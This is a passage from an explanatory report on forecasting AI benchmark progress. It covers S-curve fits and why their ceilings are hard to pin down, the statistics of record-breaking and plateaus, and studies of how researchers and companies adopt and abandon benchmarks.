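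The fit is unreliable until growth has visibly slowed. The table compares two logistic curves, one that levels off at 50% and another at 100%. The first is 50 / (1 + 24e^(−*t*)) and the second is 100 / (1 + 48.4e^(−0.935*t*)), with *t* in years.

| Year | Final level 50% | Final level 100% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 2.7 |
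| 4 | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 47.2 | 84.9 | 37.7 |

Over the first two years, the curves differ by at most a tenth of a point. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 12% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, so no fit could distinguish the curves. In year three, the difference still barely exceeds the noise. The ceiling becomes clear only from about year four, after the lower curve has passed its midpoint and begun to slow.

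Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) The logistic curve grows at the rate

*y*′ = *k* · *y* · (1 − *y*/*L*)

and *L* appears only in the last factor, which slows growth as the score approaches its limit. While *y* is small, that factor is close to 1 whatever *L* is. At a score of 5%, it is 0.90 if the limit is 50% and 0.95 if the limit is 100%, and a slightly different *k* makes up for the gap. Early data therefore reveal the growth rate and very little about the limit.

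The problem can be worse if progress doesn't follow a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half of their limit and only then slow down. Below that point, even unlimited, perfectly accurate scores would not reveal the limit. They also show curves that match up to the midpoint and then level off at different heights. Choosing the logistic formula makes it possible to calculate the limit, but the precision of the result comes from the formula rather than the data.

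Fixing the ceiling in advance avoids an unstable estimate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* scales each score between random guessing and a perfect result, then fits S-curves over time to the running best scores on selected benchmarks. According to the report, wrong labels may make a perfect score impossible, but this should matter little because most scores are still well below the ceiling. The report describes the method as a common baseline, particularly once scores have reached the middle of the range, and cautions that the total uncertainty is larger than its plotted 90% intervals.

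Fixing the ceiling at 100% is reasonable for forecasting a benchmark that keeps improving. It doesn't help diagnose a plateau, because it assumes the score will eventually approach 100%. If progress followed the lower curve in the table, the fit could match the first two years almost perfectly and then predict 85% for year six, when the actual score would be 47%.

### Published fits and their forecasts

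*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits two S-curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, and a straight line to the running best scores on five benchmarks, using models released up to December 2025. The ceilings of the S-curves are free parameters, and the Gompertz curve slows down more gradually than the logistic. The paper chooses among the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower values are better.

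| Benchmark | Points | AIC, best S-curve | AIC, straight line | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 43.5 | line chosen |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 36.0 | line chosen |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 92% |

The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is above 100%, which is impossible. Krakauer reads this as a sign that the benchmark hasn't saturated yet, but it also shows that a ceiling fitted as a free parameter can be far from any real one. On MMLU, the S-curve's AIC is only 1.1 points better than the straight line's, which is weak evidence that the curve bends.

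GPQA Diamond looks much more convincing, with a gap of 12.9. But the S-curves have four parameters, and Krakauer had only seven to ten points per benchmark. Statisticians usually correct the AIC for samples this small, and applying the standard correction to his values would favour the straight line on all five benchmarks. Since a straight line would eventually pass 100%, this shows only that there are too few points to establish where the scores will level off.

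The same weakness appears in experiments with far more control over the data. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits levelling-off curves to the performance of individual models as they receive more training, which avoids the SOTA-curve complication of different teams reporting results at irregular dates. The fits determined the lower bound on each model's ceiling well, but not the upper bound for the two models furthest from levelling off.

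Forecasting errors have a longer record outside AI. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 of 14.12 million total COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. Predictions that world oil production was about to peak also failed for decades. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curve forecasts tend to place the midpoint close to the present and are extremely uncertain about the final level. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the forecast date until the true midpoint arrived.

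A dispute over METR's measurements shows how much depends on the choice of curve. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no upper limit. METR's 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that time horizons had grown exponentially and argued that nobody could predict a plateau before growth began to level off.

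Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a single S-curve to the 15 leading models in an updated version of METR's data and put the midpoint on 6 June 2025. A second model, with separate S-curves for the basic abilities of language models and for the gains from training them to reason step by step, put the midpoint for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't rule out continued exponential growth, and they present their fits as a challenge to existing forecasts, not as a rigorous forecast of their own.

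Their two-part model also suggests how a plateau can give way to a burst of progress. Each kind of method has its own S-curve, and overall progress continues if a new kind starts improving rapidly as the old one slows. A curve fitted to the first kind's results estimates where that kind will level off, which may be far below the benchmark's ceiling.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates how much room models have left to improve on a benchmark, partly by projecting the benchmark's average score just 30 days ahead. The projection gets only 20% of the weight in that rating because short-term forecasts are so uncertain, and current scores get the rest.

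ARC-AGI-2 would have been hard for any curve fit that estimates the ceiling from the data. An S-curve fitted to its monthly record scores in October 2025, three months into the flat stretch, would have levelled off at about 16%. The record set four months later was far higher.

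## What the statistics of record-breaking predict

A flat stretch in a progress curve can happen by chance. If results vary from one system to the next, some series of attempts will fail to beat the record even though the methods, the benchmark and the level of interest haven't changed. Statisticians have worked out how long such series should be, which gives a baseline for judging a plateau.

### Records from chance alone

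The simplest model treats attempts as independent draws from one fixed distribution, which means teams don't learn from each other or get better over time. Suppose a benchmark has had *N* attempts and we want the chance that none of the next *k* sets a record.

Put all *N* + *k* attempts together. Since they come from the same distribution, each of them is equally likely to be the best. The old record survives only if the best one is among the first *N*, so

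P(no record in the next *k* attempts) = *N* / (*N* + *k*)

After 40 attempts, the chance that the next ten all miss the record is 40/50 = 0.8, so we should expect a plateau of ten attempts from chance alone. The probability of a plateau falls to 40/800 = 0.05, the level at which researchers usually start to doubt that luck is the explanation, only when it lasts 760 attempts.

Krug's *Records in a changing world* uses the same symmetry argument to show that attempt number *n* sets a record with probability 1/*n*. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, so we don't need to know how good the typical system is or how much systems vary. The expected number of records after *n* attempts is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*, which is close to ln *n* + 0.58. We should therefore expect 4.3 records in the first 40 attempts and about three more in the next 760.

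Real test scores are discrete. On a test with 500 questions, two systems can get the same number right, and a tie doesn't break the record. Ties make flat stretches more likely than the formula predicts, especially near the maximum score, where few higher scores remain.

*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains that, in the model, whether an attempt sets a record is independent of when earlier records fell. After 40 attempts, a benchmark whose last record came at attempt 39 has the same chance of a new record as one whose last record came at attempt 5.

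### Why the waits should grow

Under this model, each record is harder to beat than the one before. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) illustrates this with a record at the edge of the top 10% of the distribution, which takes ten attempts on average to beat. The new record will lie around the top 5% on average, so beating it takes about 20 attempts.

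In the long run, waits grow by a factor of about *e*, or 2.72, per record, rather than doubling as that example suggests. Suppose a record has just been set at attempt *N*. By the formula above, the chance that the next one comes later than attempt *xN* is *N*/*xN* = 1/*x*. Half of the time, the next record arrives by attempt 2*N*, but sometimes it takes far longer, and these long waits pull up the average. The natural logarithm of the growth factor averages exactly 1, so over many records the attempt numbers, and the waits between them, grow by a factor of about *e* each time.

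If a record is set at attempt 40, growth at exactly this rate would put the next three records near attempts 109, 296 and 803, after waits of 69, 187 and 508 attempts. Individual waits vary widely around this pattern. Krug shows that the average wait is infinite, because very long waits are common enough to make the sum that defines the average diverge.

### Real records come faster

Erdil and Sevilla compared this prediction with two sets of records. The first contains 1,731 world records from speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. These records cover 25 categories, each a game with a particular set of rules. The second contains 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, taken from Papers With Code data up to November 2021. The benchmarks are scored by accuracy, error rate or a similar percentage.

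In both collections, the gaps between records looked constant or grew slowly, far below the predicted growth by a factor of *e*. Erdil and Sevilla judged this by eye and considered a statistical test unnecessary, which is surely right for the longest series. The machine-learning benchmark with the most improvements has 14 record results, but the simple model predicts an average of 14 records only after about 675,000 attempts. For 50 records, the minimum for a speedrunning category in their data, the figure is about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

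The case is weaker for a typical benchmark. The machine-learning data average 3.6 improvements per benchmark, or 4.6 records if we count the first result. The simple model would produce that many in about 54 attempts, which is plausible for a popular benchmark. The researchers also chose speedrunning categories that had many records, so records in those categories were bound to look more frequent than chance would predict.

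The model counts time in attempts, but the gaps are measured in days. If researchers make more attempts every year, the gaps in calendar time can stay constant even though each record takes more attempts than the last. Krug gives the chance of a new record in any period as the number of attempts in that period divided by the total made by the end of it. If attempts double every year, each year contains about half of all attempts to date, so the chance of a new record stays near 50% a year.

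Erdil and Sevilla reject this explanation as too flexible, because the model can reproduce almost any series of records if the growth rate and distribution can be chosen freely. This is a fair objection to the model as a general theory, but the number of attempts still matters for a particular plateau, and a test of whether methods have stalled has to adjust for it.

Records can also keep coming because the attempts themselves improve. Krug describes a model in which the average score rises by a fixed amount *c* with each attempt. For one common bell-like distribution, each attempt's chance of setting a record then settles at 1 − e^(−*c*/*b*), where *b* measures the spread of scores. If *c* is a tenth of *b*, about 9.5% of attempts set records, however long the benchmark has been in use.

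*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 series containing 5,278 records from sports, games, biology and technology. Independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of the series. In technology, unlike the other fields, records tended to come faster over time. The paper also found that a rising average and a widening spread of results can produce similar record histories. The two differ in whether one record makes another soon afterwards more or less likely, which is hard to check without data on failed attempts. The distinction matters for benchmarks because a widening spread could come from more people trying risky ideas, while a rising average means the typical method is improving.

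### Predicting the size of the next improvement

Erdil and Sevilla focused instead on the size of each improvement. Improvements usually shrink as records accumulate, but unevenly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the first ten records went from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes. The nine improvements cut the time by 30%, 21%, 10%, 32%, 14%, 8%, 10%, 24% and 5%, with the fourth larger than the first. By the time of *Aster* (2026), the record was 96.8 seconds, and the paper's AI system cut it by less than 2%.

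For machine-learning benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements in log-odds. If *R* is the error rate, its log-odds are

logit(*R*) = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*))

On this scale, halving a small error rate is about the same improvement whatever the starting point. A fall from 20% to 10% is an improvement of 0.81, and one from 2% to 1% is an improvement of 0.70, although the second gains only one percentage point. The scale has no end, because an error rate of zero is infinitely far away.

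Their model for benchmark *c* is

ln[logit(*R*₍c,t₎) − logit(*R*₍c,t+1₎)] = *α*₍c₎ + *β*₍c₎ ln *t* + *ε*₍c,t₎

Here *t* is the number of the record, so *t* = 1 for the first result, *t* = 2 for the first improvement on it, and so on. The left side is the logarithm of the size of the next improvement. The terms on the right work as follows:

- *α* sets the size of a benchmark's first improvement. Its average estimate is −1.545, which corresponds to e^(−1.545) = 0.21 in log-odds, enough to take an error rate from 20% to 16.8%.
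- *β* sets how fast the improvements shrink. With the estimate of −0.573, the second improvement is typically 67% as large as the first, and the tenth is 27% as large.
- *ε* is random variation. Its standard deviation is about 1.08 on the logarithmic scale, so an improvement is often three times larger or smaller than the model predicts.

This is a random-effects model, so each benchmark's coefficients come from a distribution shared by all benchmarks. It is hard to forecast a benchmark's progress from only two or three improvements, but the model can combine that short history with what is typical of the others. In the published fit, only *α* varies between benchmarks. The same *β* describes the decline on all of them, because setting its variation to zero made the calculation more stable and didn't harm the forecasts.

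### The forecast test

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks with at least four record results, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden improvements. The mean L2 error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 16.9%, about 30% lower than the 24.0% from always predicting no change. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

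The comparison favours the model, however, because all 254 hidden results were improvements, so predicting no change was always wrong. The test included no benchmarks where results had stopped improving, on which that prediction would have been exactly right. The test therefore shows that the model can estimate the size of the next record if one arrives, but not that it can predict whether one will.

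Erdil and Sevilla ran a harder test on the speedrunning data. They added a simple model of the gaps between records and predicted the world record eight weeks later, so a forecast of no change could be correct. Their method had an error of 3.17%, against 3.99% for predicting no change. They report no comparable test for machine-learning benchmarks, where the series are much shorter.

They also tried a version with exponential decay, in which each improvement is a fixed fraction of the previous one. Its error was 17.3%, too close to 16.9% for them to say which was better. The two versions predict similar early improvements. With *β* = −0.573, the first four have relative sizes of 1, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.45. If each is instead 77% of the one before, the sizes are 1, 0.77, 0.59 and 0.46. Random variation by a factor of three hides differences this small.

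The random variation in the model also implies that a sudden leap, an improvement ten times as large as recent ones, occurs about once in every 50 improvements. At 3.6 improvements per benchmark, about one benchmark in 14 would have had such a leap. Roughly 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4 or more, which is about what the assumed distribution implies. A run of small improvements is therefore only weak evidence that a large one will not follow.

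### What the exponent implies about ceilings

If *β* is below −1, improvements shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and the record approaches a limit however many more follow. If *β* is −1 or higher, the total grows without bound. The table gives the total gain in log-odds as a multiple of the first improvement.

| Number of improvements | *β* = −0.57 | *β* = −1 | *β* = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
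| 10 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 43.6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Limit | none | none | 2.6 |

The estimate for machine learning was about −0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.46. Erdil and Sevilla reasoned that improvements would have been shrinking much faster if scores had been close to their ceilings, so they concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from saturation. They predicted that the pattern would change as scores approached the real limits, since an error rate of zero is impossible on most benchmarks.

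Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, calls the evidence tentative and says the conclusion depends on improvements following a power law. Under exponential decay, by contrast, improvements always add up to a finite total, so every benchmark has a limit. If each improvement is 77% of the previous one, the total is 4.3 times the first. The data couldn't distinguish power-law from exponential decay, so they couldn't show whether the curves were approaching a limit.

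The speedrunning results give another reason for caution, because whether the fitted model implied a limit depended on how many records were included. When Erdil and Sevilla used the first ten records in each category, *β* averaged −1.30, which implies a limit. When they used the first 50, it averaged −0.93, which implies no limit, although the confidence interval just includes −1. The machine learning fit had even less data, with fewer than four improvements per benchmark on average.

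A benchmark can also be close to its ceiling without having a steep exponent. Suppose 3% of a test's labels are wrong, so a perfect system has an error rate of 3%, and the record error falls from 10% to 7%, 5% and 4%. In log-odds, the improvements are 0.39, 0.36 and 0.23. A power law through these values has an exponent of about −0.4, which is further from −1 than the estimate for the real benchmarks, even though only one percentage point of headroom remains. The limit on the log-odds scale is zero error, so the slowdown caused by a higher floor may become visible only in the last few records.

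### Why the same archive also showed early flattening

Ott and colleagues used the same archive and found that about a third of the curves they sorted had flattened early. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, whereas Erdil and Sevilla concluded that benchmarks had plenty of room for improvement. The two results are more compatible than these conclusions suggest.

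Erdil and Sevilla's model of improvement sizes uses the order of records but ignores their dates. Suppose the record error on a benchmark falls from 20% to 16.8%, 14.9% and 13.5%. All four results could have come in 2016, followed by five years without a new record, or they could have come steadily, in 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021. The model has the same inputs in both cases, so it predicts the same next improvement.

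The same thing would happen with ARC-AGI-2. Its records of 8.6%, about 16%, 37.6%, 54.2% and 84.6% correspond to improvements of 0.70, 1.15, 0.67 and 1.54 in log-odds. These improvements don't shrink, and the plateau from July to November 2025 doesn't appear.

The model also leaves out benchmarks that stopped improving early. Erdil and Sevilla needed at least three improvements per benchmark, so 181 of their 435 benchmarks had no influence on *β*. They write that they kept only benchmarks with eight or more records, but that can't be true of the whole dataset, which averages 3.6 improvements per benchmark. Many of the excluded benchmarks may have stalled or lost their users. But Ott and colleagues also excluded benchmarks with short histories, so selection can't explain the whole disagreement, and neither result covers benchmarks that stopped improving almost immediately.

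The choice of scale probably explains some of the difference between Ott and colleagues' findings and Erdil and Sevilla's. Suppose the record error halves every year, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. In log-odds, the three improvements are almost equal, at 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71. In accuracy, they are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, so more than half of the total gain comes in the first year. Ott and colleagues, who scaled the raw scores, would see a curve that flattens, while Erdil and Sevilla would see steady progress.

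A single *β* for all benchmarks could hide differences between them. If improvements shrank quickly on a third of the benchmarks and slowly on the others, the average could still be well above −1. Ott and colleagues were trying to separate different kinds of curves, which this model wasn't built to do.

The real ceilings were unknown in both studies. Both results can be true if, on many benchmarks, new records were still fairly large improvements, but with long flat stretches between or after them. Lost interest, slow progress in methods or chance could produce this pattern.

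### Newer records

Erdil and Sevilla's conclusion about saturation applies to benchmarks as they stood in November 2021. Krakauer's tentative fits for MMLU and GPQA Diamond suggest that the leading scores on some tests popular since then are now much closer to a limit. An average taken before these scores existed can't be used to estimate how much headroom is left today.

The time between records at the top has become shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

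These waits between records shrank, although the simple statistical model predicts that they should grow. Better methods are one explanation, but companies releasing more models each year would also shorten the waits. Counting the models released between records would help distinguish these explanations.

### A model with leaps and small steps

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, did count attempts. Their preprint covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, from superconductors to Formula 1. The AI data again come from Papers With Code, with 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks, or about 27 per task. In all nine areas, they found that:

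- most attempts fell within a few long plateaus, with records clustered in between;
- records accumulated faster than independent draws would produce, but the rate still fell over time;
- the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it tended to wait for the next one.

The last finding contradicts the simple model, in which the time since the previous record is irrelevant. Yin and Wang explain it by distinguishing two kinds of attempt. They treat each solution as many components, each with its own score. A radical attempt replaces all the components at random, while an incremental attempt changes one component of the current best solution. Once that component improves, the search moves to the next one, where an improvement may again be easy to find. One success can therefore lead quickly to others, until the search reaches a component that is hard to improve.

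If a task has had *N* attempts, *Q* of them since its last record, the chance that the next *k* set no record is approximately

[*N* / (*N* + *k*)] × [*Q* / (*Q* + *k*)]

The first factor is the simple model's formula, applied here to radical attempts. The second factor applies the same reasoning to the component under repair, for which only the attempts since the last record count. The share of radical attempts cancels out of the approximation, so we don't need to know it. The approximation is most accurate for large numbers of attempts, so the table's values, for *N* = 40, are only rough.

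| Attempts since the last record | Chance that the next 10 are flat | Further flat attempts needed to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any number (simple model) | 0.80 | 760 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 23 |

How surprising a plateau is therefore depends on how long the benchmark has already been flat. Ten more flat attempts are unremarkable after 30 flat ones, but unusual just after a record. Real records also come faster than independent draws would produce, so the simple formula overestimates how often long plateaus arise by chance. In the newer model, 120 further flat attempts would be surprising even on a benchmark that had been flat for some time. Long plateaus still occur in this model while improvement remains possible, so a long plateau doesn't necessarily mean that scores have reached the ceiling.

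The link between past and future waits could also arise because some tasks are harder than others. If we pool a task that gets a record every five attempts with one that gets a record every 50, long past waits will go with long future waits even if past waits don't affect future ones within either task. Clusters of records within individual tasks would be better evidence for Yin and Wang's mechanism than the pooled correlation. Their AI data also include only published attempts that someone entered in the archive. Researchers often don't publish a method that falls short of the record, so the true number of attempts during a plateau is probably higher.

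Yin and Wang also tested whether access to the best solution affects the pace of records. In the early contests of a programming series, entrants could always see each other's solutions. Later contests hid the solutions for the first two days. Open periods produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden periods of the same length. In data-science competitions where solutions stayed private, the current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

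They suggest that the same could happen in AI, where some companies keep their leading models private. Outsiders can't make small changes to a model they can't see, so they would have to beat it with a larger leap. If a private model holds the record on a benchmark and its developer stops reporting scores, we would expect a longer plateau, even if many other teams are still trying.

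## Studies of which benchmarks researchers use and drop

A benchmark gets a new record only when someone attempts it and beats the previous best score, so a lack of new records doesn't show that researchers have lost interest. To measure interest, we have to count all attempts, including those that didn't set a record.

Four large-scale studies have measured benchmark use. Three use data from Papers With Code, and the fourth uses companies' announcements of new models.

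### Ways to measure interest

The most direct measure of a benchmark's use is the number of results reported on it. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, argue that results below the record capture an important part of the activity on a benchmark. However, researchers don't publish every attempt. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, cite the complaint that researchers need record scores on established benchmarks to get published. If reviewers reject papers that fall short, a benchmark can lose most of its reported results even if just as many people still work on it.

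Citation counts are a poor measure of benchmark use because most papers that cite a benchmark don't test anything on it. In the sample of citing papers that Ott and colleagues checked, only a small fraction reported a result. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021), a study of datasets in software research, distinguishes strong citations, where the citing paper uses the data, from weak ones, which usually mention a dataset as an example. Many of the strong citations came from the teams that had made the datasets, so even strong citations don't always show that other researchers are interested.

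Popular benchmarks also draw millions of downloads, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. But downloads are a poor guide to the number of attempts at a benchmark, because evaluation software may download the same test every time it runs, and some people download a dataset only to train on it.

For commercial models, researchers can count the benchmarks a company names in its release announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, caution that companies select these benchmarks for the public and probably run other tests too. Engineers can therefore still be using a benchmark internally after it disappears from the announcements.

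### Who sets records, and what happens afterwards

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied 25 popular benchmarks with around 2,000 results in total, or about 80 per benchmark, which is far more than the archive's average. The benchmarks include CIFAR-100, in which systems sort small photographs into 100 classes, and SQuAD 1.1, a test of reading comprehension.

The researchers wanted to know how groups react to their own results and to those of others. They defined these groups as communities, which are clusters of authors who usually work together, even across institutions. They did not use the author list of a single paper, because the same people often publish in different combinations, or the employer, because a large company has many teams. They then compared each community's activity with the number of times it raised the record to measure its efficiency.

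Communities were more likely to set records if they combined universities with companies, spanned several institutions and kept submitting results over time. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, adds that having a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook in the community also made success more likely.

A community that perseveres would have more chances to set a record even if it didn't get any better. If each attempt had a 5% chance of setting a record, a community that made ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of setting at least one. Comparing records with activity helps correct for this. Success may also come first and give a community a reason to stay.

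The finding most relevant to abandonment is that a new record "becomes a watershed for many community members", which could mean either more activity or less. Other teams might copy the winning method and try to improve it, producing more attempts, which would fit Yin and Wang's finding that records tend to cluster. Or teams might move on because a large jump left little room for improvement or put the record beyond the reach of small teams.

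We could distinguish these reactions by counting attempts in the years before and after each jump, separating jumps that nearly reached the ceiling from those that left plenty of headroom. But the reviewers' preference for record scores would distort the comparison. After a large jump, more results fall below the record and become harder to publish, so reported attempts could drop even if nobody had stopped using the benchmark.

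The European Commission describes the wider pattern as "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which researchers take up a benchmark, solve it and then move to a new one. This may well be right for famous benchmarks, but a benchmark that few people ever tried doesn't go through this cycle. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied 25 benchmarks, all of them popular, and warn against extrapolating from them.

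### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the datasets for a task. They downloaded the Papers With Code data in June 2021 and kept only broad tasks with more than 34 papers. This left 133 tasks and 26,691 papers, with 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. A paper that uses three datasets counts as three uses.

Their measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has *n* datasets, *xᵢ* is the number of uses of dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then

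*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The researchers multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

Suppose a task has five datasets with 100 uses in total. If each dataset has 20 uses, the coefficient is 0. If one has 68 uses and the others have eight each, the differences add up to 480 and the denominator is 1,000, so *G* is 0.48 before the correction and 0.60 after it. The median task in 2020 also had a corrected value of 0.60.

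Concentration also rose over time. Koch and colleagues estimated that the Gini coefficient rose by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020, using a regression that adjusted for the size and age of each task and for lasting differences between tasks. In the example with five datasets, a rise of this size to 0.60 would take the leading dataset from 59 to 68 of the 100 uses. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction there depended on the details of the regression.

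*DataFinder* (Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with a simpler measure. It divided papers into language, vision, robotics and general machine learning. In each field, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset for self-driving cars. The study's software counted a dataset as used if the paper cited its source and named it at least twice in the sections on experiments or results. A manual check of 200 of these matches found 185 correct.

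The same trend appears in some smaller fields. *LAND* (2026) reports a relatively high Gini coefficient for neuromorphic datasets, which researchers use with brain-inspired sensors and chips. However, this coefficient is based on how often dataset papers cite each other, which is a less direct measure of actual use.

A high Gini coefficient means that many datasets get little attention, so many curves could plausibly be flat because researchers lost interest or never developed any. But it doesn't show that anyone dropped a benchmark. Suppose a task has five datasets with 20 uses each, and a year later five new ones appear with two uses each. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.45, although researchers use the old datasets as much as before. If everyone instead switched from one favourite dataset to another, the coefficient wouldn't change.

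Dataset use also differs from attempts at a record, because many papers use a dataset only for training or for a task other than its original one. Koch and colleagues found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets made for a different task, even though most tasks had more datasets of their own than borrowed ones. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of recognising and locating objects, but researchers now regularly use it for generating images. A dataset can therefore be very popular while the record on its original task stops improving because too few papers try to beat it.

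### What popular datasets have in common

Older datasets have had more time to gain users, so Ott and colleagues compared datasets of the same age. Among language datasets with their first recorded result in 2018, the most popular 22% had as many papers as all the rest combined, so the average dataset in the top group had about 3.5 times as many papers as the average dataset outside it. Among vision datasets of the same age, the most popular 21% had as many papers as the rest.

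The imbalance is larger if we include all years. The top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets then match the rest combined, giving ratios of 9 and 19. Age alone probably explains some of the increase.

The researchers compared 20 of the most used datasets from the 2018 group with 20 of the least used, half from each field, to find out why some datasets became popular. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups didn't really differ.

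| | 20 popular datasets | 20 neglected datasets | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with results (median) | 14 | 2 | 0.000 |
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Own leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |
| Institutions involved (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |

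Ott and colleagues used one-sided tests, which are designed to detect a difference in only one direction and give half the p-value of a two-sided test when the difference is in that direction. This is defensible if the direction is fixed in advance. They expected competitions to make datasets more popular, but two of the popular datasets and three of the neglected ones came from competitions. A test in the expected direction would give a p-value of about 0.68. The reported 0.322 is the value for the opposite direction, so the reported values appear to be two-sided p-values cut in half.

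Doubling the p-values gives about 0.005 for leaderboards, 0.014 for types of task, 0.03 for sub-benchmarks and just under 0.05 for top institutions. With six attributes tested, one or two low p-values could easily arise by chance, and only the leaderboard result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The researchers also planned to compare publication in top conferences and journals, but their results table omits this comparison.

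The number of task types may also be as much a result of a dataset's popularity as a cause of it. A dataset with two papers can hardly have been used for five types of task, while one with 14 papers has many more chances. Leaderboards are a more promising explanation because a dataset's makers usually set them up themselves, but teams that expect many users are also more likely to build one.

The comparison is more about adoption than abandonment. A dataset with results in only two papers never had a large community that could drop it, so its curve would be flat even if the problem were easy to solve.

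### What companies report with new models

Company announcements and press releases now largely define the state of the art in generative AI, according to Baack and colleagues. They went through the release announcements for 139 models from 11 developers in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and recorded by hand the 231 benchmarks they found. Only 112 of the releases named any benchmark.

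Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

A benchmark that appears in one release has only one point on its curve. If only one developer uses a benchmark for several models, the curve compares only that developer's models. For most of these benchmarks, the announcements include too few results to show whether progress has stopped.

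Developers mostly chose recent benchmarks: 71.9% had come out in the previous three years, including 31.6% in 2024 and 28.1% in 2025. It is tempting to conclude that companies quickly drop old tests. But two very different histories would produce the same figure:

- The number of benchmarks that developers take up grows by 53% a year, and they never drop any.
- The number stays the same every year, and developers drop about a third of their existing benchmarks each year.

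In both cases, about 72% of the benchmarks in use would be less than three years old. Data from a single year can't distinguish these histories, because we can tell that a benchmark was abandoned only if it was in use at one time and not at a later one. Baack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study longer trends with their data. The 89 benchmarks with a single mention could be new tests that others will adopt, old tests that are falling out of use, or tests that never interested more than one team.

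Differences between developers hint at how benchmark use changes over time. The table shows how four benchmarks ranked among three types of model: closed models, which companies keep on their own servers; open-weight models, which anyone can download; and fully open-source models, which usually also come with their training data and code.

| Benchmark | Rank, closed models | Rank, open-weight models | Rank, open-source models |
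|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 4 | not used |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 10 | not used |
| MATH | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| MMLU | 35 | 6 | 1 |

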